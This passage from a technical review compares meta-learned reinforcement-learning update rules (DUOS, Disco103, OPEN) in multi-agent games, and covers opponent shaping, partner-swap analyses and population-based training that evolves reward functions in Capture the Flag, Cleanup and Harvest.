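A recurrent network takes in the numbers for all five states, the average reward of the match and the agent's payoff matrix. Its memory lasts for the whole lifetime, so the rule can respond to how the opponent has changed over many matches. For each state, a second network then outputs a change between −1 and 1 in the log-odds of cooperating, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of cooperating. If the agent cooperates half the time after mutual cooperation, the log-odds in that state are 0, and a change of −0.8 lowers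 the probability to about 31%. Because the log-odds can change by at most 1 per match, going from 5% to 95% takes at least six matches.

The rule processes every match twice, the second time with the two action labels swapped, and averages the results. It therefore can't learn to favour whichever action is labelled first, and must distinguish cooperation from defection by the payoffs and the course of play.

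The policy is itself a small network with 1,314 parameters, so a further step has to turn the five changes into new parameters. Let $u$ be the vector of wanted changes and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the five log-odds with respect to the parameters. The parameters then move by

$$\delta = J^{\top}\,(JJ^{\top} + \Lambda)^{-1}\, u ,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a very small term that keeps the inverse well defined. This is close to the smallest parameter change that produces the wanted log-odds. Because the log-odds are not linear in the parameters, the procedure takes three such steps and keeps the best fit. In the matrix games the network adds little, since five probabilities already describe the policy completely.

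### What the outer loop maximises

A training lifetime has 100 matches. Let $V_k$ be the agent's expected discounted reward per round after $k$ updates, computed exactly from the two policies. The fitness of a rule with meta-parameters $\omega$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{100} w_k V_k\Big], \qquad w_k = \frac14 \sum_{h \ge k} \frac{1}{h+1}, \qquad h \in \{10, 25, 50, 100\}.$$

This is the average of four averages, which cover the policies up to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 100th update. The earliest policies count in all four. Each of the first 11 policies carries about 16 times as much weight as each of the last 50, and together those 11 make up 44% of the fitness. A rule can still gain by giving up reward to train its opponent, but only if it gets enough reward in return soon afterward.

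The outer loop uses the likelihood-ratio gradient explained earlier and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each change in log-odds. It runs four lifetimes from the same starting policies against the same opponent, with different noise in each lifetime. The baseline for each lifetime is the average return of the other three. If the four earn weighted returns of 2.2, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 after some match, the first beats its baseline of 1.9 by 0.3, and the outer loop shifts the rule towards the changes that the noise produced at that point in the first lifetime.

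In the first stage of training, self-play made up 40% of the opponent mixture and naive learners another 40%. The remaining 20% was split evenly between opponents that almost always cooperate and opponents that almost always defect. This stage took 800 outer updates and about 410,000 lifetimes. A second stage, described below, added opponents trained to exploit the rule.

### A naive learner and a changing policy

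At the start of a lifetime against a naive learner, each player cooperates in about half the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over 50 matches, DUOS averages 3.96 points a round and the naive learner 0.90, less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed by always defecting. This learner takes larger steps than any DUOS trained against, so the rule also works against somewhat faster learners.

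Lee and colleagues then tested whether DUOS's final strategy could have produced this result alone. They played the policy DUOS had reached by match 50, unchanged from the first match onwards, against the same learners with the same starting policies. The learners ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, and the fixed policy averaged 1.42 points. The learners' cooperation with DUOS therefore comes from how its policy changes over the lifetime.

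The test rules out only the final policy, and other fixed policies can also steer a learner. Extortion strategies do this, and *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trained fixed policies that led both artificial learners and people towards outcomes that suited the policy's owner. But an opponent that finds its best reply can always get at least 1 point a round, so a fixed policy can earn at most about 4.33 a round against it, less than the 4.39 DUOS earned in the last match.

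The theory of no-regret learning contains a similar result. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player facing a no-regret learner can always earn at least as much as from the best fixed commitment. The player can earn strictly more if the learner has more than two actions and mostly picks whichever has done best on average so far. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) adds that the profitable course of play may pass through situations that a repeated commitment would never reach. The player can't beat the best fixed commitment against a learner with low swap regret, because such a learner could have gained little by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. These theorems don't cover the gradient learner that DUOS faced, but they show that profiting from a change of strategy is not limited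 to neural networks.

The learner's own update may explain why it keeps cooperating while DUOS defects. A gradient step on log-odds contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the probability of cooperating, $p$, is 50% but only about 0.01 when it is 99%. A learner that is almost certain to cooperate therefore reacts slowly when cooperation stops being rewarded. DUOS could first train it to cooperate and then exploit it for many matches. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

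### Copies and shared credit

When the same rule plays a copy of itself, both players cooperate in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% by the end. Rules from different training runs also cooperate with each other. The agent isn't told who its opponent is, so the rule's different responses to a copy and to a naive learner can depend only on how they play.

In self-play, however, the outer loop credited both copies with the average of their returns. A player that defects against a cooperating copy earns 5 points but is credited with only 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If the copy defects, cooperating is credited with 2.5 and defecting with 1. Cooperation is better in either case, so the self-play part of training no longer poses a dilemma, and the fitness measure partly built in cooperation with copies.

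The difference between the two kinds of credit shows up in the gradient. Let $V(a,b)$ be the return of an agent whose rule has meta-parameters $a$ when it plays an agent whose rule has meta-parameters $b$. With both set to $\omega$, the outer loop follows

$$\text{individual credit: } \frac{\partial V}{\partial a}, \qquad\qquad \text{shared credit: } \frac{\partial V}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial b}.$$

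Individual credit is what an agent gains when only its own rule changes, while shared credit is what it gains when its partner's rule changes too. Consider a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player's rule is just a probability of cooperating, set to one half. Raising a player's own probability changes its return at a rate of −1.5, and raising its partner's changes it at a rate of 3.5. Individual credit includes only the first rate, so its gradient favors defection. Shared credit adds the two rates to get 2, so its gradient favors cooperation.

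Lee and colleagues also trained a shared-credit variant only in self-play, without any naive learners, fixed strategies or exploiters. Starting from random policies, its copies reached full cooperation by the ninth or tenth match. In contrast, Meulemans and colleagues used individual credit and found that their learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection when they met only each other. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but shared credit seems to remove the need for naive learners.

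A direct test would repeat the original training but credit each copy with only its own return. Lee and colleagues report no such run. If the copies still cooperated, the mixture of partners would be enough to produce cooperation, and selection on individual return alone could produce a rule that exploits naive learners and cooperates with copies of itself. If the copies defected or tried to extort each other, the averaged credit would explain most of the 99.8%.

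Other work gives reasons to expect either outcome. M-FOS agents learned to cooperate on individual returns, as did the mixed pools of Meulemans and colleagues and of Weis and colleagues. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, found that evolved reward functions became selfish when each was scored on its own agent's return and partners were matched at random, but scoring them on the group's return produced cooperation. The first set of results is the closer comparison because the DUOS mixture contains 40% naive learners. But the prediction is uncertain because DUOS copies keep updating during a lifetime, while the learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues kept their policies fixed.

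### Training against exploiters

After the first stage, Lee and colleagues ran six rounds modelled on PSRO. In each round they froze the rule and used evolution strategies to train a new opponent to maximise its own return against it. Unlike ordinary opponents, this exploiter saw DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. They then calculated which mixture of exploiters was hardest for all the earlier versions of the rule, and trained the rule for another 200 updates. The exploiters made up 30% of the new training mixture, self-play 30%, naive learners 25%, and fixed or nearly fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat the remaining 15%.

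They measured the effect by training a new exploiter against each finished rule. They defined exploitability as how much more the exploiter scores against the rule than a reference strategy does. The reference strategy is random play in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the other games.

| | Before exploiter training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability in matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 |
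| Exploitability in the prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| Opponents beaten in matching pennies | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In matching pennies, exploitability fell in all ten runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the change was small enough to be due to chance, and the tournament score hardly moved. The cause of the improvement is partly unclear because the later rule had 1,200 more outer updates than the earlier one and trained against more varied naive learners and fixed strategies.

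As the figure of 0.078 indicates, a purely self-interested opponent with privileged information found almost nothing better than tit-for-tat against the finished rule. Cooperation with DUOS is therefore hard to undercut once the rule exists, at least for exploiters that this search can find. An outer loop with individual credit might still fail to find such a rule.

### The tournament

Lee and colleagues held one tournament for each of five games. In the matrix games, every pair of methods played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches for each combination of their trained versions. A method's score is its average reward against the other methods. Four methods competed in all five tournaments.

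| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game, per step | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 3.42 | 0.05 | 0.815 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 3.58 | 0.33 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 3.67 | 0.19 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | −0.20 | 1.53 | 3.34 | −0.29 | 0.391 |

DUOS ranked first on the normalised average, although it was the best method only in the prisoner's dilemma. If methods tested on fewer games are included, it ranked second in matching pennies, third in chicken and the Coin Game, and fifth of seven in the stag hunt.

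The normalisation gives a score of 1 to the best entrant in each game and 0 to the worst, however close their raw scores are. In chicken, raw scores ranged only from 1.34 to 1.56, yet this gap of 0.22 counts as much as the gap of 0.64 in the prisoner's dilemma. The normalisation also makes the result sensitive to which algorithms take part. The naive learner's normalised score in chicken was 0.20 before SHAPER joined the tournament and 0.87 afterwards. DUOS led the overall ranking in both cases.

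DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma despite earning less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, because the score counts points earned regardless of what the opponent gets. Much of its total came from the 3.96 points a round it earned against the naive learner. With the naive learner excluded, DUOS still averaged 1.93 against the remaining opponents, ahead of 1.83 for LOLA-OM, a version of LOLA that estimates its opponent's policy from observed actions.

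The pairings also show that a rule can cooperate with its copies without cooperating with other shapers. DUOS earned 1.73 against M-FOS, 1.93 against SHAPER and 1.28 against POLA-OM, a later relative of LOLA, all far below the 3 points of mutual cooperation. These opponents earned only slightly more. DUOS came closest to cooperation with LOLA-OM, at 2.58 to 2.76.

### Chicken and stag hunt without retraining

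In chicken and the stag hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, while M-FOS and SHAPER had trained on each game. The transferred rule still led copies to cooperate, with averages of 2.92 out of 3 in chicken and 3.79 out of 4 in the stag hunt.

DUOS did worse in chicken against M-FOS and SHAPER, which mostly drove straight. DUOS did not swerve either, so the players crashed in most rounds. DUOS earned 0.11 against M-FOS, which earned 0.30. DUOS may have carried this behavior over from the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to a player who always defects. In chicken, the best reply to a player who always drives straight is to swerve.

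A rule trained on chicken learned to swerve. It earned 0.98 against M-FOS, which earned about 3.87. In the tournament without SHAPER, this rule scored 2.11, compared with 1.81 for the transferred rule, but it ranked third instead of first because it raised its rivals' scores by even more than its own. It was also much easier to exploit, with an exploitability of 0.885 compared with 0.020. Selecting on a learner's own return would therefore favour the rule that swerves over the transferred rule, which crashes, but selecting on rank would do the opposite.

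In the stag hunt, the transferred rule earned more than each opponent it played but finished fifth. The only way to earn more than a partner in this game is to hunt hare while the partner hunts stag, which gives up the 4 points that both could have had. In the field without SHAPER, a rule trained on the stag hunt scored 3.67 and placed second, whereas the transferred rule scored 3.42 and placed fourth.

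### The Coin Game

The Coin Game has too many situations for the rule to specify a separate change in each one, so Lee and colleagues sorted them into nine scenarios according to which coin each player had last picked up. For each scenario, the rule outputs a multiplier between −1 and 1, which scales an ordinary REINFORCE update. REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods, makes an action more likely if the reward that followed was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse. A multiplier of 0 would cancel the update, and a negative one would reverse it.

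After training, all nine multipliers lay between 0.99 and 1.00. The outer loop had recovered plain REINFORCE, with no sign of shaping. DUOS earned 0.23 a step to the PPO naive learner's −0.22, but lost to M-FOS and SHAPER. Two copies of DUOS earned only 0.014 each, close to the average of zero that players get by picking up every coin.

Lee and colleagues blame the form of the rule, which can only rescale a step that REINFORCE has already chosen. A lifetime in this game also allows only 15 updates, so learning as fast as possible may help more than subtly influencing the opponent. That would explain why every multiplier is at its upper limit. The rule's form can't fully explain the poor self-play score, since the variant trained only in self-play used the same form and earned 0.075 a step, about as much as M-FOS trained in self-play.

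### What limits the comparison

Every rule was trained on a single game, and matching pennies needed a separate rule for each role. The payoff matrix is an input, but it doesn't change during training except when labels are swapped, so the rule can learn little about how different payoffs should change the way an agent learns. Lee and colleagues propose training one rule across several games, an approach that helped DiscoRL. The Coin Game is the only game here that needs more than five probabilities to describe a policy, and no shaping appeared in it.

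The entrants also trained against different partners. M-FOS, SHAPER and the COALA-PG reconstruction trained only against naive learners, while DUOS also trained against copies of itself, exploiters and fixed strategies. Part of DUOS's lead may come from this broader training rather than from learning an explicit rule. A version of M-FOS trained partly in self-play cooperated slightly better with its partner than DUOS did in the prisoner's dilemma, but it was not in the tournament.

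Some of the baseline comparisons are uncertain. Lee and colleagues checked each method against its original results and excluded Advantage Alignment and LOQA, two recent methods, because their own versions of them failed the checks. They kept SHAPER in the prisoner's dilemma although it fell slightly short of its original results. Reciprocator, which shapes opponents through an extra reward tied to their returns, passed with its released code but failed with the formula in its paper. The COALA-PG reconstruction came last in the prisoner's dilemma, the only game they tested it on. Its score is weak evidence about the original method because the reconstruction lacked the mixed-pool training that produced cooperation in the original experiments.

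The algorithms also had unequal access to information, mostly to DUOS's disadvantage. M-FOS and the naive learner received the opponent's exact policy after each match in the matrix games. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM knew both players' payoffs, and Reciprocator could play 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update. But SHAPER and the COALA-PG reconstruction had less information than DUOS, because they worked from their own history and were not given the payoff matrix.

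## A single-agent update rule placed among other learners

Unlike DUOS, which came from a search in which agents interacted with other learners, Disco103 came from a search in which each agent had an environment to itself. Luo and Li used the released Disco103 to train agents alongside a partner that was also learning. They compared it with MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), which trains every agent with PPO and lets the value estimates use information from all the agents during training. They also tested OPEN, the learned optimiser, as a replacement for Adam in the same PPO set-up.

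### The tasks

Most of the experiments use simulated robots. In wind flocking, two agents move together through wind, and the wake of one shelters the other. In navigation, each agent has its own goal, and the pair succeeds only when both are at their goals at the same time. In joint passage, two agents must get through an opening together. Luo and Li also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and score by delivering soup.

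The first experiments used three simpler games, in which Disco103 scored below MAPPO in all 24 paired runs. It also scored below a version of PPO in which each agent learns independently in the two games with opposed sides, but beat that version in the third game, where the agents share the work of covering several landmarks. The later experiments are all cooperative, so they test whether Disco103 copes with a changing partner but not whether it would exploit one.

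### The four-way partner swap

When a team improves, the agent under study (the focal agent) may have become more skilled, its partner may have, or the two may have picked up habits that work only for that pair. To separate these, Luo and Li saved both policies before and after training and tested all four combinations. Let $J_{10}$ be the team's return when the trained focal agent plays with the untrained partner, $J_{01}$ the return for the opposite pairing, and $J_{00}$ and $J_{11}$ the returns when neither or both have trained. Then

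$$J_{11}-J_{00} = \underbrace{(J_{10}-J_{00})}_{\text{focal agent}} + \underbrace{(J_{01}-J_{00})}_{\text{partner}} + \underbrace{(J_{11}-J_{10}-J_{01}+J_{00})}_{\text{combination}}.$$

Suppose an untrained pair scores 10 and the trained pair scores 20. If the trained focal agent scores 9 with the untrained partner, and the untrained focal agent scores 14 with the trained partner, the gain of 10 splits into −1 from training the focal agent, 4 from training the partner and 7 from combining the two trained agents.

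In short navigation runs with Disco103, the team gained 1.066 while the focal agent's own contribution fell by 0.119. That contribution could fall without any loss of skill, since an untrained partner may give the agent little chance to use what it has learned. The combination term can also include skills that any competent partner would bring out. Luo and Li therefore tested the focal agents with ten unfamiliar partners. Their average score changed by −0.036, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the agents had learned almost nothing they could use with anyone else.

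MAPPO's team scores can also overstate how well its agents do with unfamiliar partners. In one set of wind-flocking runs, MAPPO teams gained 1.464, but the focal agents gained only 0.254 with unfamiliar partners. Disco103's corresponding gains were 1.448 and 0.799. But in another set at the same wake strength, MAPPO agents gained more than Disco103 agents with unfamiliar partners (0.456 versus 0.275), so neither method transfers better in every set of runs.

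### Coupled and decoupled partners

A learning partner improves over time and adapts to the focal agent. Luo and Li separated these effects by changing where the partner's experience came from. A coupled partner learns from the episodes it plays with the focal agent, while a decoupled partner gets the same number of updates but learns from a separate copy of the task, so it improves without responding to the focal agent.

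A follow-up experiment of 288 runs varied the strength of the wake in wind flocking from zero to 1.5 times its normal value. The table shows the team's return averaged over training. The last column is the benefit of coupling for Disco103 minus the benefit for MAPPO.

| Wake strength | Disco103, coupled | Disco103, decoupled | MAPPO, coupled | MAPPO, decoupled | Difference in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
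| 0 | 0.30 | −0.17 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | −0.34 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | −0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The difference between coupled and decoupled Disco103 agents grows by about 0.255 for each unit of wake strength, and it grew in all 12 sets of matched runs. This trend comes from one task at six wake strengths, though Luo and Li call it a scaling law. More than half of the largest difference is present with no wake, so most of the benefit of a live partner comes from something else. The difference grew because decoupled agents did worse in stronger wakes, while coupled agents did no better. MAPPO scored higher than Disco103 at every wake strength.

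Part of the explanation may be that Disco103 learns slowly at first and a coupled partner makes up for the focal agent's weaknesses. This can't be the whole explanation, because coupled Disco103 agents also improved with unfamiliar partners at every wake strength, while decoupled ones got worse on average.

The benefit disappeared in runs eight times as long, where coupled Disco103 teams finished at 1.207 and decoupled ones at 1.232. The longer runs also undermine another of the proposed laws, that algorithms depend more on live feedback when more of their learning procedure is learned. In the short runs, coupling changed the final return by −0.04 for MAPPO, 0.17 for OPEN and 0.70 for Disco103, which is the order this law predicts. In the long runs, the changes were about −0.01, 0.24 and −0.03, which don't support that order, though there were only four or five runs per condition.

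### Eight times more training in navigation

The short runs lasted about 131,000 steps, whereas the shortest lifetimes in the search for Disco103 lasted 20 million. It is therefore unsurprising that Disco103 started badly in navigation, where its coupled teams finished 1.10 points behind MAPPO's. After about 1.05 million steps the order had reversed:

| Coupled training, long runs | Disco103 | MAPPO |
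|---|---|---|
| Return with own partner | 1.829 | 1.742 |
| Gain in return with unfamiliar partners | 1.383 | 1.249 |
| Episodes completed with own partner | 67.7% | 94.5% |
| Episodes completed with unfamiliar partners | 46.1% | 95.0% |

Disco103's lead in return with the agents' own partners is small and statistically significant in only one of two tests. Its lead with unfamiliar partners is clearer. But MAPPO teams completed the task far more often. Luo and Li suggest that Disco103 pairs settled on compromises that kept the agents close to their goals without getting both of them there. MAPPO is still a much better choice when both robots must reach their goals.

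Decoupled training raised completion rates with unfamiliar partners from 46.1% to 56.3% for Disco103 and from 71.8% to 82.7% for OPEN. A partner that learns separately can't adjust to the focal agent's peculiarities, so the focal agent has to learn behaviour that works with a wider range of partners.

### Unfamiliar partners in Overcooked

In Overcooked, coupled MAPPO agents scored 18.49 with their own partners, while Disco103 agents scored 2.81. With ten unfamiliar partners, MAPPO agents scored 2.99 and Disco103 agents scored 9.96. Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO pairs settle into rigid conventions, whereas Disco103 agents stay flexible.

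Four partners had learned by imitating demonstrations and four by reinforcement learning, while two followed a hand-written script for making soup. The results look different, however, when the scripted partners are separated from the rest. The last column below is calculated from the reported averages.

| Focal agent | All ten partners | Two scripted partners | Other eight partners |
|---|---|---|---|
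| Disco103, untrained | 13.34 | 64.01 | 0.67 |
| Disco103, trained | 9.96 | 47.24 | 0.64 |
| MAPPO, untrained | 12.80 | 63.46 | 0.14 |
| MAPPO, trained | 2.99 | 11.48 | 0.87 |

The two scripted partners scored about 64 beside an untrained agent, so they evidently need little help. About 95% of Disco103's total came from these two, and both methods' agents did worse with them after training. With the other eight partners, MAPPO agents improved and ended slightly ahead of Disco103 agents, which hardly changed. Across all ten partners, 11.5% of Disco103 episodes and 11.7% of MAPPO episodes had at least one delivery. Disco103's higher score therefore reflects less interference with partners that needed little help, possibly because its agents had learned little.

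Luo and Li attribute MAPPO's losses to collisions, which they measure as the share of time steps in which the two cooks attempt conflicting moves or block each other. With unfamiliar partners, collisions occurred in 28.1% of MAPPO's time steps and 12.8% of Disco103's, compared with about 10% for untrained agents.

But larger increases in collisions didn't come with larger losses in score. MAPPO's collision rate rose most with the imitation-trained partners, by 29 percentage points, and the score hardly changed, though the score with these partners was already low. With the scripted partners, the collision rate rose by only 8 points, yet the score fell by 52. OPEN shows the mismatch most clearly, since its coupled agents collided less with scripted partners after training than before and still lost 32 points. Collisions may partly explain MAPPO's losses, but agents can also spoil a partner's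 work in other ways, such as by putting the wrong item in its path.

The advantage also depended on how Disco103 agents trained. As they trained with a decoupled partner, their score with the ten unfamiliar partners fell by 8.7 points, nearly as much as the 9.2 points that MAPPO agents lost under the same conditions.

### Continuing the search with a partner present

If Disco103's weaknesses come from a search that included no other learners, further meta-training with a partner might correct them. Luo and Li adapted 24 copies of the rule in this way, half with coupled partners and half with decoupled partners, and then used the adapted rules to train new agents.

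The original rule did better than the adapted rules in navigation. After coupled training, its agents gained 0.100 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.039 for rules adapted with coupled partners and 0.011 for rules adapted with decoupled partners. In Overcooked, the corresponding gains were 0.375, −0.365 and 0.206, with wide margins of error. Luo and Li emphasise that the rules adapted with decoupled partners gained 1.39 points with scripted partners, but the original rule gained 2.38 on average with scripted partners, though that estimate is less certain.

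The adaptation used only 512 outer updates on a lifetime of 128 steps, so it is weak evidence about a full-scale search. Another 48 rules trained across four lifetimes each. Luo and Li report that these rules' parameters moved far from those of Disco103, but this doesn't show whether the rules improved.

### How much belongs to the update rule

Disco103 and MAPPO differ in their networks and value estimates as well as their update rules, and Disco103 reuses stored experience while MAPPO learns only from recent play. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) shows how much stored experience can matter even with a single agent. When the actions in the simple game Catch were reversed partway through training, Disco103 recovered better than DQN, scoring 0.516 higher on a normalised scale. When both methods could store the same amount of experience, DQN scored 0.090 higher.

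Stored experience could be especially harmful when an agent's partner is also learning, because old episodes show how the partner used to behave. Luo and Li tested this by discarding experience from before a change of partner. Discarding it helped slightly in a signalling game and made no difference in navigation. Their search for better learning rates and exploration settings barely improved Disco103, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its slow start. Gaspard found that Disco103 was often behind DQN in short single-agent runs too, which suggests that the slow start may have little to do with partners.

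The comparison between OPEN and MAPPO is cleaner because only the optimiser differs. In the short navigation runs, OPEN agents did about as well as MAPPO agents with unfamiliar partners. In Overcooked, OPEN agents almost never delivered soup, even with their own partners, and averaged 0.10 points. An optimiser selected on single-agent tasks can therefore work well in one cooperative task and fail in another.

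Steering another learner could never raise fitness in the search for Disco103, so an agent using Disco103 would probably resemble a naive learner and be open to extortion. Testing this would require a game such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Luo and Li trace Disco103's behaviour to a meta-gradient that had no term for a partner's learning. But the search by Lee and colleagues also lacked that term, and DUOS still learned to steer naive learners because doing so raised its fitness.

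Luo and Li also measured how a small change in the focal agent's behaviour later affects that agent through its partner's learning. They shifted the focal agent's action probabilities slightly in one of two opposite directions, let the partner learn from the result, and then let the focal agent resume learning. The partner's learning contributed less to the later difference between the two versions under Disco103 than under MAPPO. This could mean that Disco103 is more stable, or only that it changes a policy more slowly. The measurement did not help predict how well agents would later do with unfamiliar partners.

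Some of the reported numbers also need checking. The Overcooked training length is 262,160 steps in the text but 92,160 in a table caption. Luo and Li report an entropy of 8.485 nats for Disco103's predictions and call this nearly the maximum for 600 categories, but that maximum is about 6.4 nats. These errors don't affect the partner swap, which other researchers could apply to any pair of learners.

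Luo and Li's paper appears to be the only test of Disco103 beside other learners. Li and colleagues tested discovered algorithms in multi-agent games, but those algorithms compute equilibria for all the players. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to run more such tests. Its generator has language models write parts of a learning algorithm and scores the result on problems the models haven't seen. One of the generator's 14 fields is multi-agent reinforcement learning, with 17 environments. Across all fields, algorithms written by three open-weight models ranked below the standard ones. The best model was rated 998 on a chess-style scale, compared with 1,144 for the standard algorithms.

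## Population-based training and the evolution of reward functions

Most of the outer loops described so far train a new agent from scratch for every candidate they score. Population-based training (PBT) changes the agents' settings while they train, so the search takes about as long as a single training run. Researchers first used it to tune hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and later to evolve the agents' reward functions, which lets them test whether selection produces selfish or cooperative motives.

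### How PBT works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained between 10 and 80 reinforcement learning agents in parallel, each with its own network weights and hyperparameters. Every agent goes through the same cycle:

1. It trains by ordinary reinforcement learning with its current hyperparameters.
2. The program measures its recent performance, for example its average reward over the last ten episodes.
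3. After a minimum period, between 1 and 10 million steps in these experiments, the program compares the agent with the rest of the population. If the agent is in the bottom 20%, it copies the weights and hyperparameters of a random agent from the top 20%.
4. The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues.

In a population of ten, for example, the ninth-ranked agent might copy the second-ranked agent, which has a learning rate of 0.001. The copy keeps the same skills but continues training with a learning rate of 0.0008 or 0.0012.

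On a set of three-dimensional tasks, PBT averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search using the same number of agents. Copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters helped less. Training with the final hyperparameters from the start also did worse, because the best settings change as an agent learns. Populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results.

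Inheritance in PBT is Lamarckian, since a copy starts with everything its parent has learned. This saves a great deal of computation, but it makes the search short-sighted. An agent's score soon after a change depends mostly on the weights it inherited, and a setting that would pay off only later may disappear first. In a game with other learners, this probably works against agents that give up reward now to train their partners. Some of the benefit also goes to rivals that later meet the same partners. (PBT can also expose incentives that ordinary training leaves hidden, which a later section covers.)

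### Capture the Flag

In the best-known multi-agent use of PBT, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry the other side's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map changes from match to match. *Science* published the paper, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, in 2019.

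For each match, the program picked one agent at random and then three more, preferring those that the first would beat about half the time. It then assigned the four to teams at random, so an agent's partner in one match could be its opponent in the next.

A match involves 4,500 actions per player, and agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and let PBT evolve the size of each reward. Fitness was the estimated chance of winning. The program periodically compared two agents by estimating how a team of copies of one would do against a team of copies of the other. If one team's estimated chance of winning reached 70%, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, rewards and hyperparameters. Because fitness depended on winning, an agent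 could not raise it just by evolving larger rewards.

Early in training, the agents received a large reward for picking up the opposing team's flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when the opposing team captured a flag both doubled.

One test isolates the effect of evolving the rewards. Pairs of agents played without opponents and were scored by the number of flags they brought home. Agents trained with PBT and the game's standard points scored 14 flags a match, while agents with the same network and evolved rewards scored 23. The full agent, which also had a second, slower memory network, scored 37.

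In a tournament with 40 experienced players, the full agents won more often than strong humans, and a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Two professional game testers practised against a pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of games on changing maps, although they had found a reliable way to win on one fixed map. The agents had an advantage in speed and accuracy. They tagged newly visible opponents in about half the time humans needed, and 80% of their tagging attempts succeeded, compared with 48% for humans. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than humans.

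The agents cooperated well with unfamiliar teammates, including people, but they had no incentive to do otherwise because teammates win or lose together. The designers had also made the initial reward for a teammate's capture positive. The evolutionary search therefore had to determine how much each event contributed to winning, but not overcome a conflict within the team.

### Evolving motives in Cleanup and Harvest

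Wang and colleagues applied PBT to two games that do contain such a conflict. They trained populations of 50 agents, which played in groups of five for episodes of 1,000 steps. One game, Cleanup, works much as it does in Gallego's experiments, except that agents lose time but no points by cleaning. In the other, Harvest, apples regrow only where other apples remain nearby, so a group that quickly picks everything ends up with fewer apples in total. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to tag another agent, which then loses 50.

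Each agent learned from its own game reward plus an internal reward $u$, which depended on how all five players were doing:

$$u(f) = v_1 \max(0,\, w_1^{\top} f + b_1) + v_2 \max(0,\, w_2^{\top} f + b_2).$$

The evolved reward function is a neural network with two hidden units and 14 evolved parameters. Its input, the vector $f$, contains one number per player, with the agent's own number first. In the retrospective version, each number is a running total of that player's rewards, in which a reward counts half as much after about 27 steps. In the prospective version, each number is that player's own estimate of its future reward.

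Fitness counted only game rewards, averaged over many episodes. The experiments varied who played together and who shared a reward network:

- Under random matching, any five agents could meet.
- Under assortative matching, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup the measure was time spent cleaning. In Harvest it was how far an agent's return fell below the group's average.
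- With individual reward networks, each agent carried its own network, and selection acted on that agent's return.
- With shared reward networks, the networks formed a separate population. All five players in an episode used the same one, and selection acted on the group's total return. Selection among the policies still used individual returns.

The table gives the group's total return per episode for the retrospective version.

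| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | Individual | About 0 | Moderately above 400 |
| Assortative | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Assortative | Individual | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared | As high as assortative matching | As high as assortative matching |

In Harvest, a group earns a return of 400 if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The two successful schemes did about as well as an earlier reward function that researchers had designed by hand to make agents dislike inequality.

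Assortative matching had no effect without a reward network. Agents rewarded only for their own apples probably all learn to free-ride, so there are no lasting cooperators to group together. With individual reward networks, a motive to cooperate can pass from parent to copy, and the matching protects the agents that carry it.

Equality, defined as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the players' returns, was very high in Harvest with retrospective shared networks and lower with prospective ones. In Cleanup it fluctuated and was generally lower than in Harvest, even when the group earned a lot. Equality alone is a poor goal. In one of Gallego's comparison runs, which optimised only the prompt, all ten agents cleaned and none ate, and equality reached the maximum of 1.00 while the group lost 2.87 points per step.

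The prospective networks generally did worse and were less stable, probably because they are of little use until the agents have learned to predict their own rewards.

### The reward weights that evolved

In Cleanup, one of the two output weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ evolved to nearly zero, so the output depended mostly on a single hidden unit. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents needed only to find other agents' rewards rewarding. Such an agent gains from cleaning because it lets the others eat.

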